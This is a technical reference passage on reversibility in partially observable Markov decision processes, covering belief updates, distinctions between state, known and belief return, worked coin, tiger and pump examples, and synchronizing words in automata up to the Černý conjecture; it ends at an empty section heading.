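# Reversibility over belief states in partially observed decision problems

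## Hidden states, beliefs and the belief decision process

In the theory of sequential decisions, an action is reversible if some later course of action leads back to the state before it. This definition is clear when an agent can observe the state of its world. Many agents cannot, and the standard model of their situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In this model, the agent receives only partial information about a hidden state and acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. Both the state and the belief change as the agent acts, so it is no longer obvious what reversing an action would mean.

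*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the POMDP model to work by Karl Johan Åström in 1965 and algorithmic studies by Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. AI researchers widely adopted it after Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought it over from operations research in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). Engineers now use POMDPs for robots with noisy sensors, medical treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain, and dialogue systems that infer a speaker's intent from unreliable speech recognition. Reversibility has its own literature in automated planning and in reinforcement learning (where an agent learns by trial and error). Much of it aims to keep agents out of situations they cannot leave.

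### Markov decision processes, with and without a visible state

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that always knows the current state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Most applications also attach a reward to each step, but the definitions below omit rewards because whether an agent can go back depends only on the transitions.

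An MDP allows any amount of uncertainty about the effects of actions but none about the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in a large office building that sometimes stays put when it should move and sometimes overshoots a turn. If an MDP described the robot's position completely, the robot would still know exactly where it was after every such error.

The robot's sensors are unreliable too. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and a T-junction like an L-junction. A POMDP models this by adding a finite set of observations. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to a next state s′ and produces an observation o, with joint probability T(o, s′ | s, a). The agent sees o but not s′, so its policy can depend only on its past actions and observations. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, place two familiar models at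 the extremes of how much observations can reveal. A POMDP is an ordinary MDP if the observation always identifies the state, and a blind MDP if observations carry no information, in which case the agent must rely on what it knows about the starting point and its own actions.

A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that actions generally both change the world and provide information. A robot that stops to ask the way uses time and energy, and one that drives forward into a wall learns that it is in a dead end. Trying to undo one kind of effect may well produce the other.

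### The belief and its update

An agent in a POMDP could keep track of the single most probable state and ignore the rest. Kaelbling and colleagues reject this as insufficient in general, because a lost agent should ask for directions or look for a landmark, and a best guess does not record how lost the agent is. The full belief does. It assigns a probability b(s) to every state s, and after action a and observation o the agent replaces it with a new belief b′:

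b′(s′) = (1/η) · Σₛ b(s) · T(o, s′ | s, a)

This is Bayes' rule. For each candidate state s′, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the ways the world could have reached s′ and produced o. It then divides each total by η, the sum of the totals over all candidates, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum η is also the probability, judged before the action, that the agent will observe o.

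Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with the goal at square 3. The agent can recognise the goal when it stands there, but the other three squares look alike. The action "east" moves the agent one square east with probability 0.9 and one square west with probability 0.1, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays where it is. At first the agent gives probability 1/3 to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It then takes the action "east" and does not see the goal.

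The agent ends in square 1 only if it slips west, either from square 2 or against the wall in square 1, which has probability 1/3 · 0.1 + 1/3 · 0.1 ≈ 0.067. It ends in square 2 only if it moves correctly from square 1, which has probability 1/3 · 0.9 = 0.3. It ends in square 4 only if it was already there and pushed against the east wall, which also has probability 0.3. The remaining 1/3 is the probability of being at the goal, which the observation rules out. Dividing by η = 2/3 gives a new belief of 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736.

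The calculation assumes that the agent knows the transition and observation probabilities. If its model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, given what the agent has done and seen. If the model is wrong, the beliefs will be wrong too, however precisely the agent computes them.

With a correct model, the belief is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent who has it can learn nothing more about the current state from the details of past actions and observations. It is sufficient only for the present and the future. Undoing an action also involves the state before the action, and the current belief may not preserve what the agent knew about how that state relates to the current one. The coin example below includes a case where it does not.

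Sometimes it is enough to know which states are possible, without their probabilities. The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. In the corridor, it is {1, 2, 4} at the start and still {1, 2, 4} after both moves, although the probabilities have changed considerably. MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025), a course slide deck, describes how to update the support directly by collecting every state that the action could lead to from any member, then removing those that could not have produced the observation. A world with n states has only 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, 15 for the corridor, whereas its beliefs form a continuum. If the support contains just one state, the agent knows the state, and the belief is called a certain belief, or a "Dirac belief" in the mathematical literature.

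### The belief MDP

The agent cannot see the state, but it can always compute its own belief. We can therefore treat each belief as a state, an idea that goes back to Åström. When the agent takes action a from belief b, it observes o with probability η and moves to the updated belief b′. The result is the belief MDP, an ordinary decision process in which the agent always knows its current state, which is the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues use the fact that an optimal policy for the belief MDP, together with correct updating, yields optimal behaviour in the original POMDP.

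The drawback of the belief MDP is that it has uncountably many states, even with only two hidden states. In that case a single number between 0 and 1 describes the belief, so the space of beliefs is a line segment. With three hidden states it is a triangle. The ends of the segment and the corners of the triangle are the beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) note in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* that the agent can reach only countably many beliefs from any given starting belief, since each action leads to at most one new belief per observation. The set of reachable beliefs can still be infinite, which causes much of the difficulty of computing with POMDPs.

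### Reversibility when the state is visible

For an ordinary MDP, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, put a number on reversibility. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. The degree of reversibility of that action is the highest probability of visiting s again that any policy can achieve afterwards:

φ(s, a) = sup over policies π of Pπ(the state is s at some later step | action a in state s)

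The action is reversible if φ(s, a) = 1 and irreversible if φ(s, a) = 0. In a deterministic world these are the only possible values, because either some sequence of actions leads back or none does. If outcomes are random, φ can also take any value between 0 and 1. Grinsztajn and colleagues also define a stricter version that counts only returns within K steps.

Planning researchers often use models that list an action's possible outcomes without their probabilities. In 2024, Med and colleagues distinguished two grades of reversibility for such models. An action is weakly reversible if, after each possible outcome, some sequence of events leads back to the original state. It is strongly reversible if some policy guarantees that return, assuming that every possible outcome eventually occurs if the agent keeps trying. If there are finitely many states and every listed outcome has a fixed positive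 probability, strong reversibility is equivalent to φ = 1.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add the cost of reversal, since an action is hardly safe if an agent can undo it only at great cost. Their example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except that returning a delivered item costs 10. After the agent tries to add an item to the cart, a single action restores the earlier situation, whether the attempt succeeds or the item sells out first. After the agent places an order that has not yet shipped, it can cancel the order, search again and put the item back in the cart, at a cost of 3. If the order has shipped, getting back costs at least 12. It may cost more, because the item can sell out during each new attempt to add it, and the agent must then search again. The agent will eventually succeed, but the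 cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that AI agents that use software tools might ask a human before taking actions of this kind.

To undo the order, the agent cancels it if it hasn't shipped and returns the item if it has, so the agent must know which is the case. Definitions of reversibility for visible states assume it knows this. They also let the agent choose its policy for getting back to the original state based on what that state was, because the agent saw it before acting.

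In reinforcement learning, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) studies agents that lack part of this knowledge. They see their state but are unsure of the transition probabilities. Most exploration methods of the time assumed an ergodic environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and, in the paper's informal phrase, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a robot helicopter that can crash. The paper therefore requires that an exploring agent, if recalled at a random time, be able to get home with at least a chosen probability.

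Moldovan and Abbeel use a counterexample to show that a move can be unsafe even when a way back exists. An agent can move from its start S to a state B, and it considers two maps of the world equally likely. On one map the way back from B runs through a state U, and on the other it runs through a state L. A return policy certainly exists, but the agent does not know which policy it is. Moldovan and Abbeel count the move to B as unsafe because their definition requires a single return policy that succeeds with sufficient probability across all the maps the agent considers possible. This case is close to a POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that a finite collection of MDPs with a probability for each is itself a POMDP, whose hidden part, the identity of the true MDP, never changes.

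### A coin in a closed box

The rest of the discussion uses an example small enough to check by hand. A coin in a closed box shows either heads or tails. These are the two hidden states, and the agent's belief is the probability p that the coin shows heads. The agent has three actions.

| Action | What happens to the coin | What the agent observes | What happens to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | It flips over | Nothing | p becomes 1 − p |
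| Look | Nothing | The face, without error | p becomes 1 with probability p, and 0 with probability 1 − p |
| Shake | It lands on either face with probability 1/2 | Nothing | p becomes 1/2 |

Each entry in the last column follows from the update formula. After a shake, the probability of heads is p · 1/2 + (1 − p) · 1/2 = 1/2, whatever p was. When the agent looks, it sees heads with probability η = p, and the new probability of heads is then p/p = 1. Real sensors are rarely this accurate. In the tiger problem, a standard exercise, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time. Hearing one roar from the left raises the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.85.

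In the table, shaking is the only action with a random effect on the coin, but its effect on the belief is entirely predictable. Looking has an uncertain effect on the belief, unless the agent already knows the face. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) separates the natural variability of a process from a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. A shake involves both, because the coin lands by chance and the agent then doesn't know which face is up until it looks.

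The coin's belief MDP is small, since an agent that starts with p = 0.7 can only ever hold the beliefs 0.7, 0.3, 1/2, 0 and 1. But the belief does not record how the coin's present face relates to its earlier one, which matters for going back. If the agent starts at p = 1/2, a turn and a shake both leave it at p = 1/2, but the coin certainly shows the opposite of its former face after the turn and is equally likely to show either face after the shake.

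Now suppose the box has a glass lid, so the agent can see the state. All three actions are then reversible in the sense of Grinsztajn and colleagues. A second turn undoes the first, and looking doesn't change the coin. After a shake, the agent can see how the coin landed and turn it over if necessary. Undoing any action therefore takes at most one turn.

An opaque lid does not change how the coin moves, but it makes "going back" ambiguous. It could mean that the coin returns to its former face, that the agent again knows that face, or that the agent returns to its former uncertainty about it. If an agent knows the coin shows heads and then shakes the box, the coin lands heads again half the time, but the agent cannot tell. If an agent at p = 1/2 looks and finds heads, its belief changes from 1/2 to 1 although the coin has not moved. The belief MDP is itself an MDP with a visible state, so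 the same definition of reversibility applies, with beliefs as the states to which the agent must be able to return.

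## Three meanings of return: the state, the known state and the belief

Suppose an agent with belief b takes an action a and later wants to go back. Let S₀ be the hidden state before the action and Sₜ the hidden state t steps later, counting a as the first step. Let B₀ = b and Bₜ be the agent's beliefs at the same moments. After a, the agent follows a policy, which can depend only on its own actions and observations. Going back can then mean any of the following:

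- State return: Sₜ = S₀ at some step t ≥ 1.
- Known return: at some step t ≥ 1, the agent is certain which state the world is in, and certain that this was also the state before the action.
- Belief return: Bₜ = b at some step t ≥ 1.

Grinsztajn and colleagues defined a degree of reversibility for visible states, which extends to each of these events as the highest probability that any policy can give it. A return is almost sure if some policy gives it probability 1. If an agent sees the state, its belief is always certain and correct, so the three events coincide. The definitions and derivations below are this reference's own, except where a source is named.

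### Returning without noticing

A state return does not depend on what the agent knows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain an approximate model of its environment, even if the agent cannot see the state. The theorem's goals are conditions on the hidden states, so "the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it" (Cifuentes, 2026).

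The proof uses an agent that chooses its actions at random. If the environment has finitely many states and a path from every state to every other, this agent visits every state with probability 1, even if it observes nothing. Every action in such an environment therefore has an almost sure state return. We can learn about the environment's layout from state return, but very little about what the agent can do on purpose.

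When the state is hidden, it also matters whether the agent passes through the old state or stops there. Grinsztajn and colleagues count any later visit, while Canonaco and colleagues require a strong reverse policy to end only in the original state. The difference is harmless when the agent can see the state, because it can stop on arrival. But suppose the agent knows that the coin in the closed box shows heads, shakes the box, and can then only turn the coin. The coin shows heads either right after the shake or after one turn, so turning it once makes a state return certain. Yet whenever the agent stops, the coin shows heads with probability only 1/2. State return here means a visit, the weaker requirement.

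Cifuentes suggests stating goals in terms of observations instead, so that the agent can tell when it has achieved them. This standard is too weak for return, because a blind agent always observes the same thing and would count as having returned after every action.

The same problem would affect methods that learn reversibility from experience. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), the program stores the current state and action each time the agent acts, then checks whether the agent returns to that state within the next K steps. If it does, the action's score moves slightly towards 1, and otherwise towards 0. Under stable conditions, the score settles at the probability of a return within K steps. This probability depends on the agent's actual behaviour, so it may be lower than the best any policy could achieve. The check works only if the program can recognise the state. In the four-square corridor,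 squares 1, 2 and 4 look alike, so a program that compared observations would record a return when the agent moved from square 1 to square 2.

### Known return as belief-reachability

Asadi and colleagues study a goal they call belief-reachability. Given a set X of target states, the agent achieves the goal if at some step its belief assigns probability 1 to a single state in X. Ordinary reachability requires only that the system reach a state in X, even if the agent doesn't know it has.

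If the agent knew the state s before it acted, known return is belief-reachability with s as the only target, counting from the first step onwards. If the agent did not know the state, it must also work out what the state was. The agent can then keep a probability distribution over pairs of a possible former state and a possible current state. These pairs are the states of a larger POMDP, in which the first member of each pair never changes. Known return is belief-reachability in this larger POMDP, with the pairs whose two members are equal as targets.

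Bork and colleagues use a looser standard for goals. They count a belief as a goal belief if every state in its support is a goal state, so the agent can be certain it has reached the goal without knowing which goal state it is in. For example, an agent that starts at p = 1/2 and turns the coin twice is certain that the original face is up again but doesn't know which face that is. If the agent only has to leave things as it found them, known return is too demanding a test. Known return matters when the agent must also use the state, for example to report it or to choose an action that is safe only on heads.

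Asadi and colleagues show that ordinary reachability is a special case of belief-reachability. They start with a POMDP and a target state s*, and make s* absorbing, so the world stays there once it arrives. This does not change the probability of reaching s*. They then add two absorbing states, ⊤ and ⊥, and a test action that moves the world to ⊤ if it was in s* and to ⊥ otherwise. The agent observes which of these two states the world is in after the test.

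The highest probability of knowingly reaching ⊤ in the new problem equals the highest probability of reaching s* in the old one. The new probability cannot be higher, because only s* leads to ⊤. The agent can get arbitrarily close to this bound by following a good policy for reaching s* for long enough and then testing once. Any method for computing belief-reachability would therefore also compute ordinary reachability, which no algorithm can do for all POMDPs, even approximately.

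The agent in the earlier example shook a coin it knew to show heads and can now only turn it. In the modified problem, the coin freezes as soon as it shows heads. After one turn it is certainly frozen on heads, and the test leads to ⊤ with probability 1, so the degree of state return is 1. In the actual problem, the coin does not freeze and the agent has no test, so it never again knows which face is showing, and the degree of known return is 0.

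### The coin under different sets of actions

The table below classifies the coin for an agent that starts at p = 1/2. "Yes" means the return is almost sure, and "no" means it has probability 0 under every policy.

| Available actions | Action taken | State return | Known return | Belief return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Turn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turn, look | Turn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn, look | Look | Yes | Yes | No |
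| Turn, look, shake | Turn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn, look, shake | Look | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn, look, shake | Shake | Yes | No | Yes |

If the agent can only turn the coin, its belief stays at 1/2, so it never knows which face is up. It returns to its starting belief immediately, because that belief never changes.

If the agent can also look, it can recover completely from a turn by looking, inferring that the coin previously showed the opposite face, and turning it back. But looking has no belief return, because it sets p to 0 or 1, and neither a turn nor another look can bring p back to 1/2.

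Shaking the box lets the agent return to its earlier belief. If the agent looks, sees heads and then shakes the box, its belief is p = 1/2 again, as it was before it looked. But the coin now shows tails with probability 1/2, so it may not be back in its original state.

Shaking at p = 1/2 leaves the belief unchanged, yet it is the only action in the largest set that has no known return. The agent can look afterwards, but it will see only how the coin landed, and nothing it can still observe depends on the former face. A state return is still certain because turning the coin over once after the shake brings up the other face, and one of the two faces must be the former one.

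If the agent knows the face at the start, every action in these three sets has all three kinds of return, because the agent can undo a shake by looking and, if necessary, turning the coin. When the starting state is known, known return and belief return are the same event, because the original belief was certainty about that state. A known return always includes a state return, even if the agent was uncertain at the start.

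### Regaining an exact belief

A 50–50 belief about a coin is unusually easy to regain, because a fair shake produces that belief. Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.7 instead and looks. Its belief is now 1 or 0, and the only other value it can reach is 1/2, by shaking, so it can never return to 0.7. If the coin were bent so that it landed heads 70% of the time, a shake would restore the belief exactly. In general, the environment must contain a source of randomness with the right odds. The agent cannot supply the randomness itself by deciding at random whether to turn the coin, because it would know what it had decided.

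*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) studies the reachable belief space, the set of all beliefs that some sequence of actions and observations can produce from a given starting belief. An action taken at belief b has some chance of a belief return exactly if it can lead to a belief from which b is reachable. Ahmadi and colleagues enclose the reachable set in a larger set instead of computing it exactly. This enclosure can prove that a belief is unreachable, but not that it is reachable.

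One of their examples has two states, two actions ("stay" and "switch") and an observation for each state. If the observations are never wrong, the agent knows the state after one step, whichever action it takes. It then never returns to an uncertain belief, even if it chose "stay" and the state did not change.

With unreliable sensors, a belief return can also happen by luck. In the tiger problem, suppose the agent can only listen, starts at 1/2, and first hears a roar from the left, which raises its belief in "left" to 0.85. Each roar from the right cancels one from the left, so the agent is back at 1/2 whenever it has heard equally many from both sides. If the tiger really is on the left, the standard formula for a random walk gives a probability of 0.15/0.85 that the counts ever become equal. If the tiger is on the right, they become equal with probability 1. The total probability of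 a belief return is

0.85 · (0.15/0.85) + 0.15 · 1 = 0.30.

The tiger has not moved. In the 30% of cases where the agent regains its uncertainty, it does so because half of the roars it heard were misleading.

An agent can miss a state return, but it always notices a belief return because, as *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) points out, it always knows its own belief.

### What belief return guarantees about the hidden state

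An almost sure return to the exact belief constrains the world as well as the agent's opinion. Call a set C of states a trap if no action leads out of it, such as the set of all states in which a vase is broken. If an action has an almost sure belief return, the hidden state cannot have entered any trap along the way.

To prove this, let τ be the first step after the action at which the belief is b again, and suppose the agent's policy guarantees that this step comes. If the agent's model is correct, its belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so the hidden state has distribution b at step τ, as it did before the action. The probability of being in the trap is therefore b(C) at both times. If the world was in the trap before the action, it is still there at step τ, and these cases account for all of the probability b(C). The probability that the world started outside the trap and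 is in it at step τ is therefore zero.

The argument holds only if the return is almost sure. Suppose a pump works with probability 0.9 and is beyond repair with probability 0.1. Running it at high speed breaks a working pump with probability 0.1, and the agent does not notice, so the probability of a broken pump rises to 0.19. The agent then applies a test that every working pump passes and that a broken pump passes with probability 9/19. The pump passes with probability 0.81 + 0.19 · 9/19 = 0.9, and after a pass the probability that it is broken is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. The agent therefore regains its original belief in 90% of cases, but in 4.7% of those cases it has broken a working pump. In the other 10% of all cases, the pump fails the test and the agent knows that it is broken.

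The argument also depends on the agent's model being correct. An agent whose model leaves out the effect of high speed would compute the same belief after every run, while the true probability of a broken pump kept rising.

An almost sure belief return implies an almost sure state return. Suppose the agent takes action a, follows its policy until the belief is b again, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Each round starts from the same belief, so the hidden states at the ends of the rounds form a Markov chain. If the state has distribution b at the start of a round, it also has distribution b at the end, so b is a stationary distribution of the chain. In a finite Markov chain, every state with positive probability under a stationary distribution recurs with probability 1. The original state s therefore recurs, on average after at most 1/b(s) rounds.

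For the coin, a round could consist of a look and a shake. The former face comes up again after two rounds on average, since each shake has an even chance of producing it. But when the belief first returns, the coin may well show the other face, and an agent that stops then has not restored the former one. Exact belief return therefore rules out hidden permanent damage but does not necessarily restore the individual state.

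The converse fails, because looking at the coin has a state return but no belief return if the agent cannot shake it afterwards. An agent that required almost sure belief returns would never do permanent damage, but it would also refuse to look at the coin in this case.

### Weaker forms of belief return

Exact belief return rules out many harmless actions. One way to relax it is to accept any belief within a distance ε of b, where the distance is the sum of |Bₜ(s) − b(s)| over all states. In the 70–30 coin example, a shake leads to a belief at distance 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 from the original, so it counts as a return only if ε is at least 0.4.

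Nearby beliefs are usually worth about the same to the agent. *rho-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous epsilon-Optimal Value Functions* covers problems in which the reward can depend on the belief. If this reward changes at most in proportion to the distance between beliefs, the best total reward over a fixed number of steps does too. Asadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for belief-reachability. If two beliefs have the same support, their highest probabilities of achieving the goal within a given number of steps differ by at most the distance between the beliefs.

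The condition on supports is necessary. The beliefs p = 1 and p = 0.99 are 0.02 apart, but an agent that can only turn the coin will never know the face if it starts at p = 0.99, whereas it already does at p = 1. Goals that concern only the hidden state don't need the condition. For any fixed sequence of responses to observations, the probability of success is an average over starting states, weighted by the belief, so a small change in the belief changes that probability only slightly.

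The argument about traps also holds approximately. If the agent is sure to come back within ε of its original belief, the probability that the world entered a given trap in the meantime is at most ε/2. But the agent must keep comparing with its original belief. If it compares only with its belief just before the latest action, the errors can add up. With ε = 0.01, each action can add 0.005 to the probability of a trap, so a hundred actions that each pass the check can raise it by 0.5.

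A measure of return can give partial credit instead of using a cut-off. For visible states, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) starts with the highest probability of ever reaching a given state. It then adds a discount factor γ below 1, which reduces the credit for a return after N steps to γᴺ. A further version also gives some credit for states that resemble the target, scaled by e^(−δ), where δ measures how different they are. The same formula works in the belief MDP if beliefs replace states and δ is the distance between beliefs.

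Another option is to require only that the new belief have the same support as the old one, even if the probabilities differ. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, consider goals that the agent must achieve with probability 1 while having probability 0 of ever entering a forbidden state. If the agent can guarantee such a goal from one belief, it can guarantee it from every belief with the same support, because a policy succeeds with probability 1 from a belief exactly when it does so from every state in the support.

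The weights in a belief can be decisive for any requirement weaker than a guarantee. A belief that a pump is broken with probability 0.01 has the same support as a belief that it is broken with probability 0.99. If return only requires the same support, an agent could go from the first belief to the second, almost certainly breaking the pump, and still count as having returned.

Checking for such a return by looking at supports alone is also risky. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) note in *Revelations* that a policy can reach a given support almost surely in the simplified model whose states are supports, yet fail to do so in the POMDP. Suppose an alarm rings half the time if there is a fault and never otherwise. While the alarm is silent, the support remains {fault, no fault}, and a ring reduces it to {fault}. In the simplified model, a ring has the same positive probability at every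 step, so the alarm almost surely rings eventually, but in the POMDP it never rings if there is no fault.

The most permissive option is to accept any belief that is at least as good as b for every later goal. For the guaranteed goals of Junges and colleagues, removing states from the support always leaves a belief that is at least as good, because every state the agent might then reach was also possible before. By this standard, looking at the coin needs no undoing, because the agent moves from the support {heads, tails} to a single face and can still guarantee any goal it could guarantee before.

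This removes the objection to harmless learning, but it also permits serious harm, because the agent may destroy anything it slightly doubts is intact. An agent that is 99% sure that a pump works cannot guarantee any goal that requires a working pump. If it destroys the pump, the support shrinks from {working, broken} to {broken}, and the agent loses no goal that it could have guaranteed before.

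Considering probabilities of success as well as guarantees solves this problem, because the chance of having a working pump tomorrow falls from 0.99 to 0. But the set of goals must then be chosen carefully. If it includes, for every state s, the goal of being in s right now, the new belief must give each state at least its old probability. Since the probabilities in each belief add up to 1, the two beliefs must be equal, and the weakest form of belief return becomes equivalent to the exact form.

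*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a less strict measure for visible states. The measure rewards the agent for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, where each task is to reach a particular state. One of these tasks is to return to the starting state, so the measure penalises every side effect that a reward for reversibility alone would. But because it averages over tasks, it can stay the same when the agent loses the ability to reach one state and gains the ability to reach another.

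## Proofs that a state can be recoverable when the agent cannot recover it

If a system can be moved from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, an agent that sees the state can always return to an earlier one, but an agent that does not see it may be unable to, even if every action is deterministic. A system with four states is enough to prove this.

### An action that merges two states

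A system has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Action a moves it from each state to the next, and from 3 back to 0. Action b moves it from 3 to 0 and does nothing in the other states. The agent observes nothing.

Repeating a leads from any state to any other. An agent that knows the state can also undo b. If the system was in 0, 1 or 2, b changed nothing. If it was in 3, b moved it to 0, and the sequence a a a returns it to 3.

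Now suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 each to states 0 and 3, and takes action b. This leads to state 0 in both cases, so the agent knows the current state. But to undo b, it would have to do nothing if the original state was 0 and take a three times if it was 3. Any sequence of actions it chooses now leads to the same final state in both cases, and that state can match the original one in only one of them. The agent's best chance of stopping in the original state is therefore 1/2.

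As with the shaken coin, looking afterwards would not help, because nothing the agent can still observe depends on the former state. A sensor would help only if it worked during b, for example by clicking when b moves the system.

Action b has an almost sure state return from this belief, because the sequence b a a a visits all four states, but the agent cannot tell when to stop, so known return has probability 0. Belief return also has probability 0, because the agent knows the state after b and, in a deterministic system, will know every later state too. Action b makes the agent certain of the present state by making the original state impossible to work out, whereas a shake leaves the agent unsure of the coin's present face as well as its original one.

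### Reaching a known state without looking

Merging can help an agent that has no idea which state the system is in. The agent can bring the system to state 0 with the sequence b a a a b a a a b. The table tracks the belief support, the set of states the system might be in.

| Action | Possible states afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 2 |
| a | 1, 2, 3 |
| a | 0, 2, 3 |
| a | 0, 1, 3 |
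| b | 0, 1 |
| a | 1, 2 |
| a | 2, 3 |
| a | 0, 3 |
| b | 0 |

Each b removes one possibility by merging state 3 into state 0. The moves around the ring remove none, but they bring two possible states to the positions where b can merge them.

The agent can then use a to take the system to any state it likes. A blind agent can therefore put the system into a specified state, such as a factory setting, but cannot return it to whatever state it found it in.

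In any deterministic system without observations, an agent that starts with two or more possible states cannot learn the current state and still be able to restore the original one. It can learn the current state only through an action sequence that takes all the possible starting states to the same state. No continuation of that sequence can then return the system to whichever state it started in.

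### Synchronizing words

Automata theory studies such sequences for deterministic finite automata, which have finitely many states and whose next state is determined by the current state and the action. Actions are called "letters" and sequences of actions "words". A synchronizing word, or reset word, takes every state to the same state. Berlinkov, Ferens and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization of strongly connected partial DFAs and prefix codes*, describe an observer who knows how a system works and which letters it reads, but not its state. If every letter is possible in every state, the observer learns the state if and only if the system reads a reset word.

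Manufacturers can use this idea to orient parts on a conveyor belt. The parts arrive in arbitrary positions, and a fixed series of obstacles turns them until they all face the same way, without any sensor. *Tilt Automata* (2026) applies the theory to gathering particles that all respond to the same external control.

A decoder that has lost its place in a message has the same problem. *Quadratic reset bounds for finite maximal prefix codes* (Chadha, 2026) gives the example of a code with the codewords a, ba and bb. A decoder that starts in the middle of a message is either between codewords or just after the first b of one. In both cases an a completes a codeword, so a single a resets the decoder.

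We can test whether a system with n states has a synchronizing word by checking pairs of states, instead of tracking supports from the full set, of which there are 2ⁿ − 1. Fernau and Rystsov (2026) note in *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* that a synchronizing word exists exactly if, for every pair of states, some word takes both to the same state. The condition is necessary because a synchronizing word merges every pair. It is also sufficient, because the agent can pick two states from the current support, apply a word that merges them, and repeat this until one state remains. Each round removes at least one possibility, so n − 1 rounds are enough.

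An automaton with n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states. According to *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026), the best known test runs in time proportional to the number of letters times n². The test works backwards from merged pairs to find all the pairs that can lead to them.

The pair argument also bounds the length of the shortest synchronizing word. A shortest route to a merger never visits the same pair twice, so merging a pair takes at most n(n − 1)/2 letters, as *An exact compress-with-another threshold in a binary automaton family* (2026) notes. At most n − 1 mergers are needed, so some synchronizing word has at most n(n − 1)²/2 letters. For the ring, this bound is 18 letters.

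States 0 and 2 are the one pair in the ring that takes the full six letters to merge. The shortest word that merges them is a b a a a b, which passes through all six pairs. Because of this pair, removing possibilities as fast as possible can make the whole word longer. After the first b, the agent could shrink the support from three states to two with a a b, one letter sooner than in the table. But that leaves states 0 and 2, which take six more letters to merge, for a total of ten instead of nine.

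The pair test applies when the agent knows nothing about which of the n states the system is in. An agent often knows that the system is in some smaller set of states, and it may be able to merge these even if no word merges all n. In such a system, merging one pair may send other states to ones that can never be merged, so checking pairs is not enough. Szykuła notes that deciding whether any word synchronizes a given set is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on all large instances.

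Sometimes the agent only needs to be sure that the system is not in one particular state. Szykuła calls a word that guarantees this an avoiding word. In the ring, b avoids state 3, and b a, b a a and b a a a avoid states 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Ruling out any single state takes at most four letters, compared with nine to be certain of the exact state. Researchers conjecture that 2n − 2 letters are always enough to avoid a state in a synchronizing system with n states, but the best proven bound is (n − 2)(n − 1) + 2.

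### The Černý bound

The nine-letter word is the shortest that synchronizes the ring. The ring is the four-state member of a family that Jan Černý published in 1964, with its states renumbered and its letters exchanged. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (Volkov, 2025) gives the shortest reset word for every member, which has length (n − 1)² for n states. The Černý conjecture is that no synchronizing system with n states needs a longer word.

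The Černý conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to Fernau and Rystsov, and Păun (2026) also treated it as unproved in *G+ Method and Černý Conjecture*. The best general upper bound, due to Yaroslav Shitov, grows like 0.1654n³, where n is the number of states. For 100 states, its leading term is about 165,000 letters, whereas the conjecture allows 9,801. Volkov notes that nobody has proved an upper bound proportional to n².

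Many special cases of the conjecture are settled. Volkov lists a proof for systems in which one letter cycles through all the states, as the letter *a* does in the ring. In July 2026, Zhu used OpenAI's Codex to prove the conjecture for the wider class in which repeating one letter eventually brings every state into the same cycle (*The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent*).

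Most systems synchronize much faster than the worst case. Szykuła cites a result of Chapuy and Perarnau that a system with two letters and randomly drawn transitions has, with high probability, a reset word of length at most proportional to √n · log n. A typical system of this kind therefore has letters that merge states, and a blind agent can learn where it is fairly quickly but loses the ability to restore the state it started in.

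Decoders can also have short reset words. In one binary code, one codeword is the letter a repeated nine times, and all the others have ten letters. Its decoder has 1,022 states, so the Černý bound is more than a million letters, but Chadha proves that the shortest reset word has 161.

If actions have random effects, an agent may be able to get as close as it likes to certainty about the state without ever reaching it. *Robust Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2014) uses a system with a single action, which moves it into a permanent state with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it was. After k repetitions, the system is in the permanent state with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ. This probability exceeds 0.99 after seven repetitions but never equals 1, so a blind agent would never be certain of the state.

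### Homing sequences

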